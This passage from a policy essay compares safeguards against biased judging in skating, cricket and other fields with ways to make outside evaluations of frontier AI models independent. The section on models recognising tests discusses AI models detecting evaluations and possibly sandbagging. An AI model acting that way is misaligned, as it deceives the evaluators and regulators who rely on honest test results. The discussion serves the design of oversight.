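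Marks were published with the judges' names in all these seasons, so naming alone can't explain the decline. The first fall came after the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics and told its reviewers to report suspected cases at every competition. The ISU also changed the marking scale that year. The second fall coincided with another suspension and more detailed statistical checks. The timing suggests that enforcement helped, and published names let outsiders check whether the ISU was doing its job.

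Liu and Shen measure each judge against the rest of the panel, so the gap would also shrink if the other judges became more generous to the same skaters. Braeunig warns that strict monitoring can push judges to agree with their colleagues, because judges whose marks stand out are more likely to be punished. Monitoring that looks only for outliers can't detect a bias the whole panel shares.

### Affection or calculation

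A judge may favor a compatriot without meaning to be unfair, because both grew up with the same style of skating. Liu and Shen tested this explanation in competitions with a random starting order. Judges added about 2.0% of the scale for a compatriot who skated first and 1.3% for one who skated last. The effect of shared taste shouldn't depend on a random draw. Liu and Shen argue that a judge who has seen the whole field knows whether a higher mark would change the placings, and how much higher it must be. They conclude that something other than taste or familiarity explains at least a fifth of the average increase for compatriots.

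The effect of starting order may have an innocent explanation. Early in a competition, judges have seen few performances to compare, so their personal tastes may have more influence. The judges' treatment of rivals is harder to explain innocently. In the second round, judges lowered a rival's score by about 0.26% of the scale if the rival skated soon after the judge's compatriot and the compatriot still had a chance of a good placing. The penalty disappeared if the compatriot was already out of contention.

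These results suggest that at least some of the bias is calculated. Home umpires in cricket seemed to respond more to social pressure, so the same safeguard may work differently on different judges.

### What trimming does to five marks

Many judged sports use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose five honest judges would give a performance 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4. The table shows what happens when one or two of them inflate their marks.

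| What the judges do | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| The judge who would give 8.2 gives 9.2 | 8.40 | 8.27 |
| The same judge gives 8.35 | 8.23 | 8.25 |
| The judges who would give 8.1 and 8.2 both give 9.2 | 8.62 | 8.63 |

Trimming works well against a single extreme mark. It cuts the effect of the first inflated 9.2 from 0.20 points to 0.07, and a 10 would have no more effect than the 9.2. The remaining 0.07 arises because trimming drops the 9.2 instead of the honest 8.4, which now counts.

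Dropping the highest and lowest marks works badly against a small bias. If a biased judge on a five-judge panel gives 8.35 and that mark is neither the highest nor the lowest, it stays in and makes up a third of the average instead of a fifth. Most national bias is small enough to remain in the score this way. The better estimates of it in Braeunig's review range from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of judges' marks for the same performance. Liu and Shen calculate that dropping the top and bottom marks from a nine-judge panel removes only a small part of a typical judge's bias.

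Trimming also fails against a bloc. When two judges inflate their marks together, the rule drops only one of the inflated marks, along with the honest 8.0 that would have pulled the average down. If a third judge joins them, even taking the middle mark won't help. Trimming therefore works only when biased judges are few, extreme and independent of one another.

Honest judges can also give unusual marks because they noticed something the others missed. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports Zitzewitz's finding that panels lose important information when they discard outlying opinions.

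In skating, trimming cannot remove some of the bias, because a separate technical panel identifies each jump and spin and decides its difficulty, which sets the points that every judge's marks build on. Liu and Shen estimate that a compatriot in charge of that panel raises a skater's score by 0.37% of the scale. In the same analysis, a compatriot judge's marks are 1.86% higher, but they are one of nine sets, so they add about 0.2% to a plain average. The official in charge of the panel may therefore affect the score more than a single judge does, although the estimate for that official is less certain than the one for judges.

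Liu and Shen redrew the panels for the 2026 Winter Olympics by computer, under the ISU's rules, to see how much the choice of judges matters. A different team won the ice dance title in 45% to 57% of the redraws, and a different skater won the women's title in 20% to 27%. Some of these changes may reflect honest disagreement, so the figures don't measure bias alone.

One recommendation is to keep the leading skaters' federations off the judging panel where possible. Acrobatic gymnastics already bars judges from scoring gymnasts from their own country in finals. This removes the conflict of interest instead of trying to reduce its effect by averaging scores, but it requires enough trained judges from countries without a contender. It also wouldn't stop a judge from doing a favor for a friend in another federation.

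### Publicity as a correction

Publicity seems to have worked unusually well against referee bias in American professional basketball. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that referees called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own. Newspapers covered the finding widely in May 2007. In a 2018 follow-up with Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers reported that the bias had continued until the coverage and then disappeared.

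The bias lasted until the coverage, so a slow change in attitudes is unlikely to explain why it ended. But this was one league and one burst of publicity, with no similar league that went without coverage to compare it to, so something else that happened around the same time could have contributed.

Publicity has reduced bias less in other sports. "Are cricket umpires biased?", published in *New Scientist* in 1981, showed that home teams in Australia, India and Pakistan had significantly fewer leg-before-wicket (LBW) decisions given against them. Sacheti and colleagues still found a home advantage under home umpires in matches played from 1986 onward. Skating judges' marks have been public since 2016, and the judges have favored compatriots in every season since.

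One possible reason is that basketball referees gained nothing from racial bias and would have been ashamed of it, so they had good reason to correct it once they knew. A skating judge whose federation wants high marks already knows about the bias and may be rewarded for it. If so, publicity would work best on judges who don't want to be biased. The amount of attention also matters. Probably few umpires read the *New Scientist* article, while a basketball referee could hardly have missed the news in 2007.

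### Video review

Cricket began trialling its Decision Review System in 2008 and introduced it officially in late 2009. Either team can challenge an umpire's decision, and an official then checks it using replays and ball-tracking. A team can't challenge again after two unsuccessful challenges in an innings, so it has a reason to save its challenges for decisions that look wrong.

Sacheti and colleagues found that video review had no detectable effect on the number of leg-before-wicket (LBW) decisions or on home bias. Only 277 innings in their sample used video review, and the margin of error allows for anything from about 14% fewer LBWs to 17% more. Both teams had to agree to use it, so matches with video review may have differed from matches without it.

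All the matches with video review had two neutral umpires, so there was little home bias left for it to remove. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how well review would work on biased umpires. The number of LBWs is also a poor measure of accuracy. If reviews overturn ten wrong "out" decisions and ten wrong "not out" decisions, umpiring has improved but the total is the same.

A better study would compare how often each team's challenges succeed. If umpires favor the home team, visitors should win a larger share of their challenges, assuming both teams are equally good at choosing which decisions to challenge. The study would still miss decisions that nobody challenged and close calls where the technology lets the umpire's decision stand.

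## Which safeguards carry over to AI, and which fail

Cricket's governing body could impose neutral umpires because a home team that refused them would have had nobody to play. The regulator in Gujarat had similar power over the factories. An AI developer can usually refuse a judge. Many of these safeguards therefore carry over only if the law gives someone else a say in who judges.

### What is binding and what is only proposed

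Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Draft rules from March 2026 specify what a developer must open up, including its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its servers and every level of access its own employees have. Uuk (2026) explains in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft also lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could track the tests.

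The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none.

The US Congress has not required outside evaluations. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would go further. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft bill.

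| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators the developer finds |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer, which must say how far it used outsiders |
| Illinois audit law | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| White House accord | Nonbinding | Auditors each company hires |
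| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations; the government must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations, without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |

So far, the binding American laws are the weakest on independence. California's law requires developers to disclose whether they used outsiders but doesn't require them to use any. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

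Anthropic's draft bill would bar tying evaluators' pay to their results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this limit could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

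A law can also increase the pressure on those who judge capability claims. If a developer needs approval to release a model, as under the MONITOR Act, it gains far more from a mild report than it would under a voluntary scheme, so who picks the verifier matters more.

### A judge the developer didn't choose

Random assignment prevents a developer from picking a lenient judge, as long as the developer can't refuse the judge it gets and several judges could do the job. The EU meets the first condition because the Commission chooses the experts. The Commission could choose them at random if it had enough experts.

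The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, reported in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous assessments. It also said that few people combined skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Developers may benefit if people believe that hardly anyone is qualified to judge them, but the shortage seems real. Evaluators also specialise, so choosing them at random would be fair but could send a biosecurity group to test for deception, where its assessment would be useless.

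Exceptions also do more harm when the pool is small. If three organisations can test for a given danger and the developer may strike one name before the draw, it can always remove the strictest. With ten organisations, a single strike would matter much less.

Random assignment could start now with work that many people can do, such as rerunning benchmarks, regrading free-text answers or reviewing the argument in a safety report. It isn't yet practical for deep investigations inside a developer, for which there may be only one or two suitable teams.

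### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Pooled payment requires only that someone other than the developer hold the money and that the fee cover the cost of honest work. A proposal that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would create an AI Assessment Fund to choose and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time.

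The proposed contributions are small for the companies involved, although cost is the obvious objection to them. Anthropic's planned spending on its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work in total. If such an assessment cost $1 million, the smallest contribution would pay for ten.

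Control of the fund is a bigger problem. The proposal calls for an independent nonprofit to run it, but suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founders and provide the initial money. Developers compete for customers, but they all benefit from mild evaluations, so a fund under their control could favor lenient assessors without favoring any one company. The proposal includes advice from civil society as well as industry, which helps, but contributors should have no vote on which assessors get the work.

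A company could also stop contributing to the fund after a harsh report. The assessors would know this, so a voluntary fund only partly removes their reason to keep each developer happy. Compulsory contributions would solve that, but no law or bill in the table above is known to require them, and the fund itself is still a proposal.

The White House accord has each company hire its own auditor, and Anthropic's draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators, so evaluators would still want developers to rehire them. Paying evaluators from a common fund would carry over well to AI, but the main obstacle is that nobody has required developers to pay into one.

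### Measuring the same model twice

A back-check requires a second measurement of the same thing, which is harder when developers change their models every few weeks. But AI suits back-checks better than pollution does in one respect. Smoke from a chimney disperses, while a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let someone run it again a year later.

The second tester also needs the original settings and procedure. The Frontier Model Forum admits that a near-identical version of the model and full documentation are often hard to get. A law could require developers to keep both for two years, which would cost little compared with training the model.

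Evaluators should keep records too. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends keeping complete logs of the model's inputs, its answers and any scores from AI graders. The guidance is voluntary, and it covers testing methods rather than who pays the tester.

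With those logs, a back-checker can regrade old answers without rerunning the model. Suppose an evaluator grades 200 answers and gets 20 wrong, all in the developer's favor. A back-check of 40 random answers, the same share that the colleges repeated in Gujarat, would catch at least one error about 99% of the time and four on average. Four errors that all favor the developer would need an explanation, because they are less likely than a single error to be accidental.

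Repeating the test itself is harder. The developer may have seen the questions the first time, so the second tester may need new ones of the same difficulty. The EU's draft ban on tracking evaluations would help, as would running the model on machines the developer can't monitor.

For scored tests, back-checks are probably the most useful safeguard the AI field could borrow now. They work less well for judgements such as METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research.

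### Models that recognise a test

Back-checkers from the engineering colleges in Gujarat arrived unannounced, so factories couldn't clean up for the visit. But an AI model may detect from the wording of a task that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the evaluator and the back-checker will get the same wrong answer.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts of both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure probably understates current models' ability.

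A model that recognises a test won't necessarily perform differently, but evaluators can't always rule that out. Uuk quotes METR's warning that its 2025 evaluation of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. A developer can benefit from a low score on a weapons test even if it didn't intend the model to underperform.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting whenever a model says it suspects it is being tested, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how advances in AI could weaken audits and monitoring. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, for instance by using tasks recorded from customers with their consent. They can also inspect the model's internal activity,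 if the developer lets them. None of the older safeguards deals with models that recognize tests, because their designers only had to consider people.

### Why hiding the developer's name isn't enough

In a clinical trial, a blinded assessor can rate a wound without learning which dressing covered it. Blinding an AI evaluation is easy if the answer is a letter or a number, but longer answers have a style that AI graders can recognise.

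In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked other models to name the author, without a list of candidates. Three leading models identified the developer of about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, the best model was right only 35% of the time.

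The clues the models used included GPT models' curly quotation marks and the spaces Claude put around its dashes. An organiser could standardise punctuation, but some clues are harder to remove. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier could still tell models apart after researchers shuffled the words of each answer.

Hiding the name therefore does little in a contest between the biggest developers, but it should work better for comparing versions of the same developer's model. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026, so a grader would struggle to favor a new version over an old one. Desai and colleagues used texts with a lot of style, and short technical answers may be harder to identify.

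An AI grader can favor its own style without consciously identifying the author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models ranked answers to medical questions. Every model, even a Qwen model whose answers almost never came first, ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of that bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten models judged sets of story requirements. Models had picked the requirements from a common list, so the sets contained none of their own wording. Under blind conditions, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Blinding thus counters the influence of names, but it can't remove a preference that the text itself triggers.

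It is uncertain how strongly AI graders prefer their own answers. A weak grader may choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, and would choose the same answer if another model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this and found that only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Those examples still accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in the earlier findings. OPOR-Bench found almost no self-preference in its report-writing task.

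Detailed scoring rules don't fully prevent AI graders from favoring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persisted when graders had to mark against specific criteria, especially for answers they recognised. Using a grader from a company with no model in the contest is simpler. If that isn't possible, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a way to correct for preferences between models of the same family.

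Public voting has a similar weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) describes a simple analysis that reveals which model made an anonymous picture. Someone who wanted one company to win could use it to find that company's pictures and vote for them. Small changes to the pictures make them harder to identify but also lower their quality.

The judges may need anonymity as well, since a reviewer who criticises a developer could lose access to its models. But Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public. It was most accurate for people whose writing was familiar to it. Someone who has published many AI evaluations is easy to recognise, and the developers they criticise own the best tools for identifying them.

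*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes another test, in which a much weaker model read only a paper's title and abstract and picked the right author from five candidates 42% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the human participants were right 11% of the time. Leaving a name off a report no longer reliably hides its author, so an evaluator who wants to speak freely needs legal protection from retaliation.

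### Registering a test before running it

Registration worked in medicine because leading journals required it, but AI has no such gatekeeper. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice, and asks evaluators to write and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model. But it doesn't create a public register or say that anyone should ignore unregistered results.

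Registering a test in advance adds little credibility to a developer's self-reported score on a public benchmark, because the developer can run the benchmark in an afternoon, keep the result to itself and register the test only if the score is good. A drug company can't do the same, since it would have to treat thousands of patients in secret before registering a trial. Registration works much better for AI when an outside evaluator holds the questions, because the developer can't try them first.

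Evaluators can register the final run of a test without fixing every prompt in advance. AI researchers could object that they need to adjust a test as they go, because a confusing prompt makes a model look weaker than it is and evaluators often find the right one only by trying several. The network's guidance allows for this by having evaluators try ideas on a handful of questions, tune their settings on 70% to 80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for one final run.

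Using only part of a test for the final run makes the result less precise. If a model gets half the answers right, a final run of 25 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for the full set of 100. The test has to be four times as long to regain the lost precision, which is affordable for multiple-choice questions but expensive for tasks that each take a specialist a week to write.

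Registration could help most with disputed definitions. If Anthropic and METR had agreed in advance on one main analysis of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, and on how to treat a result within its margin of error, each would have had less room to choose afterwards. They would still have argued about which analysis was right, but without knowing which side would benefit.

### Rotation, cooling-off and the shortage of experts

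Rotation relies on the new judge having no reason to please the party being judged. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that leaves one will look to the others for business and may later want the first back as a client. A reputation for leniency would still help it win work. The study of American audit partners found little benefit from rotation on average. An AI evaluator would also have to spend part of a short placement learning how an unfamiliar developer's systems work.

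The Tech Policy Press proposal also includes rotation, but has a fund pick the next assessor. Rotation could then at least break up friendships between evaluators and a developer's staff. If the developer picks the replacement, rotation gives it a regular chance to find someone more lenient.

Cooling-off rules apply to individuals who change employers. The EU's draft covers an expert's ties over the preceding 12 months, but only requires the Commission to consider them. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years. Europe's food safety agency requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

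A strict rule would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accepts this objection and proposes a transition. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer but couldn't keep ties to any developer while serving. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the past year would exclude them. The Commission would also consider ties up to three years old to the developer under evaluation. In both periods, evaluators would have to wait 12 months before taking a job with any developer.

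The wait after the evaluation seems the most valuable part, because it affects what the judge hopes to gain from the verdict. But AI changes so fast that a year away could make a researcher's skills less valuable, and some good people will refuse the job unless someone pays them for the wait, which the common fund could do.

A cooling-off period doesn't remove the conflict created by shares, which former employees may hold for years, sometimes because they can't sell them. Someone with a large holding should not vote on the verdict, however long ago they left, but they could still explain how the developer's systems work, as on the American heart-disease panels. Cooling-off therefore carries over in a modest form, while rotation by itself achieves little.

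### Telling readers about the stake

Disclosing a conflict of interest works only if readers can work out how far to discount a biased verdict. Readers of AI evaluations seldom can, because few have an unbiased report to compare and the most important evidence is often secret.

Evaluators may not know what counts as a conflict of interest. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes an industry that has no shared definitions of that term or of independence, and in which many evaluators also do other business with the companies they might judge. The EU's draft doesn't require its experts to declare their interests, though the Commission's rules for its AI scientific panel do. Uuk recommends public declarations that cover three years and include research funding and free computing power as well as jobs and contracts.

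Declarations of interest take little effort and are worth having, mainly because other safeguards depend on them. A regulator can't keep a shareholder out of an evaluation without knowing about the shares. But a developer or evaluator shouldn't be able to treat a declaration as resolving the conflict. In the coin-jar experiments, advisers gave worse advice after disclosing their stake, and nobody has tested whether AI evaluators do the same.

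### Opening the records without giving away secrets

Anyone can recheck Arena's public votes or a published proof. When an evaluation takes place inside a developer, publishing the records conflicts with the need to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. Evaluators also need access to the records themselves.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access to a model into three levels. At AL1, the evaluator sends questions to the model, reads its answers and gets little other information. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and much more documentation. AL3 allows full inspection, and the evaluator can also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

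These levels are an attempt to interpret the EU Code of Practice, which promises evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying how much. Charnock and colleagues match the lowest level to what the Code calls best practice. On that reading, a developer could meet one of the Code's standards while showing evaluators very little. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big improvements, and AL3 when a model makes a sudden leap or when the release depends on the evaluation.

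The time allowed for an evaluation also matters. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with little time and shallow access will miss things, so a developer can influence the verdict by limiting both, without trying to persuade the evaluator.

Developers have a serious security objection to outside access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that nobody remembers to switch off. The report still aims to make access possible, by matching each kind of access to its risks and each risk to a precaution. It does so even though Google supported the project and developers joined its workshops, which might have led it to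 favor caution.

Inspectors in other industries already read sensitive papers in guarded rooms, use accounts that expire automatically and work on systems that log every file they open. Charnock and colleagues think such methods can deal with most of the danger. They acknowledge that some newer tools, which let an evaluator test a model without seeing its secrets, are still too slow or awkward for large-scale use.

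Precautions like these help the first evaluator, but not readers who see only a redacted report. A second evaluator could read the sealed records under the same precautions and say publicly whether they support the conclusion. Uuk notes that the EU's draft doesn't require the Commission to publish even a summary of its findings, which leaves outsiders dependent on the Commission's word.

Open records carry over fully for public tests. For secret tests, a confidential second review is a reasonable substitute if the developer doesn't choose the reviewer.

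### Who could be neutral

A neutral panel needs members with no stake, or at least with stakes that favor different outcomes. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" in the field today. She heads an evaluation company, so she has experience of the problem and also stands to gain from more support for evaluators.

The SAFE AI Act would deal with this by making the government the judge. Public evaluators don't need a developer's fees, and the law would give them access. But Hashim and colleagues describe the regulator in all three bills as part of the Commerce Department, so it would have the same stake in American companies' success as CAISI does. Officials could go easy on a company the government sees as vital to competition with China, or be hard on one that has annoyed the president. A company that wants mild treatment would also know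 which officials to lobby.

Adding a second judge helps prevent capture if the developer can't choose between the two reports, as issuers could with credit ratings. A developer that sells in both America and Europe could face public evaluators in each, and it would have no right to suppress the harsher report. Officials who had gone easy on a company would risk embarrassment when the other report came out. This only works if both evaluators publish their findings.

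The international network could also supply fairly neutral evaluators. For example, Singapore or Kenya could lead a comparison of American and Chinese models. Both trade with the United States and China, so they would not be perfectly neutral, but neither has a leading developer to protect. Such a comparison would be difficult to arrange because developers and their governments may refuse to give foreign officials access to a frontier model. It would be much easier for models with public weights.

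Dropping the highest and lowest verdicts, as skating does with judges' marks, would be a mistake. With three evaluators, only the middle verdict would remain, and if only one evaluator had found a danger, that finding would be discarded.

### Verdicts on each safeguard

| Safeguard | Condition it relied on | Does AI meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Several able judges, and no right to refuse one | In the EU, the law allows it; experts are too few | Use now for simple checks, later for deep ones |
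| Pooled payment | An independent payer and a fee that covers the work | Affordable, but no law requires it | Carries over if contributions are compulsory |
| Back-checks | The same thing measured again soon | Yes, if developers keep each version and its logs | Carries over well for scored tests |
| Rotation | A new judge with different interests | Rarely, with so few developers | Fails on its own |
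| Cooling-off | Enough experts without recent ties | Not yet | Carries over in a modest form, with a transition |
| Disclosure | Readers who can correct for bias | Seldom | Too weak alone, but other safeguards need it |
| Advance registration | No secret rehearsal, and someone who rejects unregistered results | Only where outsiders hold the questions | Carries over for outside tests |
| Blinding | A judge who can't recognise the source | Yes for fixed answers, often not for long texts | Fails between the biggest developers' texts |
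| Neutral panels | Judges without a shared stake | Partly, across several countries | Carries over if the developer can't pick among reports |
| Open records | Outsiders who can see the evidence | Yes for public tests, no for secret ones | Carries over, with confidential review for secrets |
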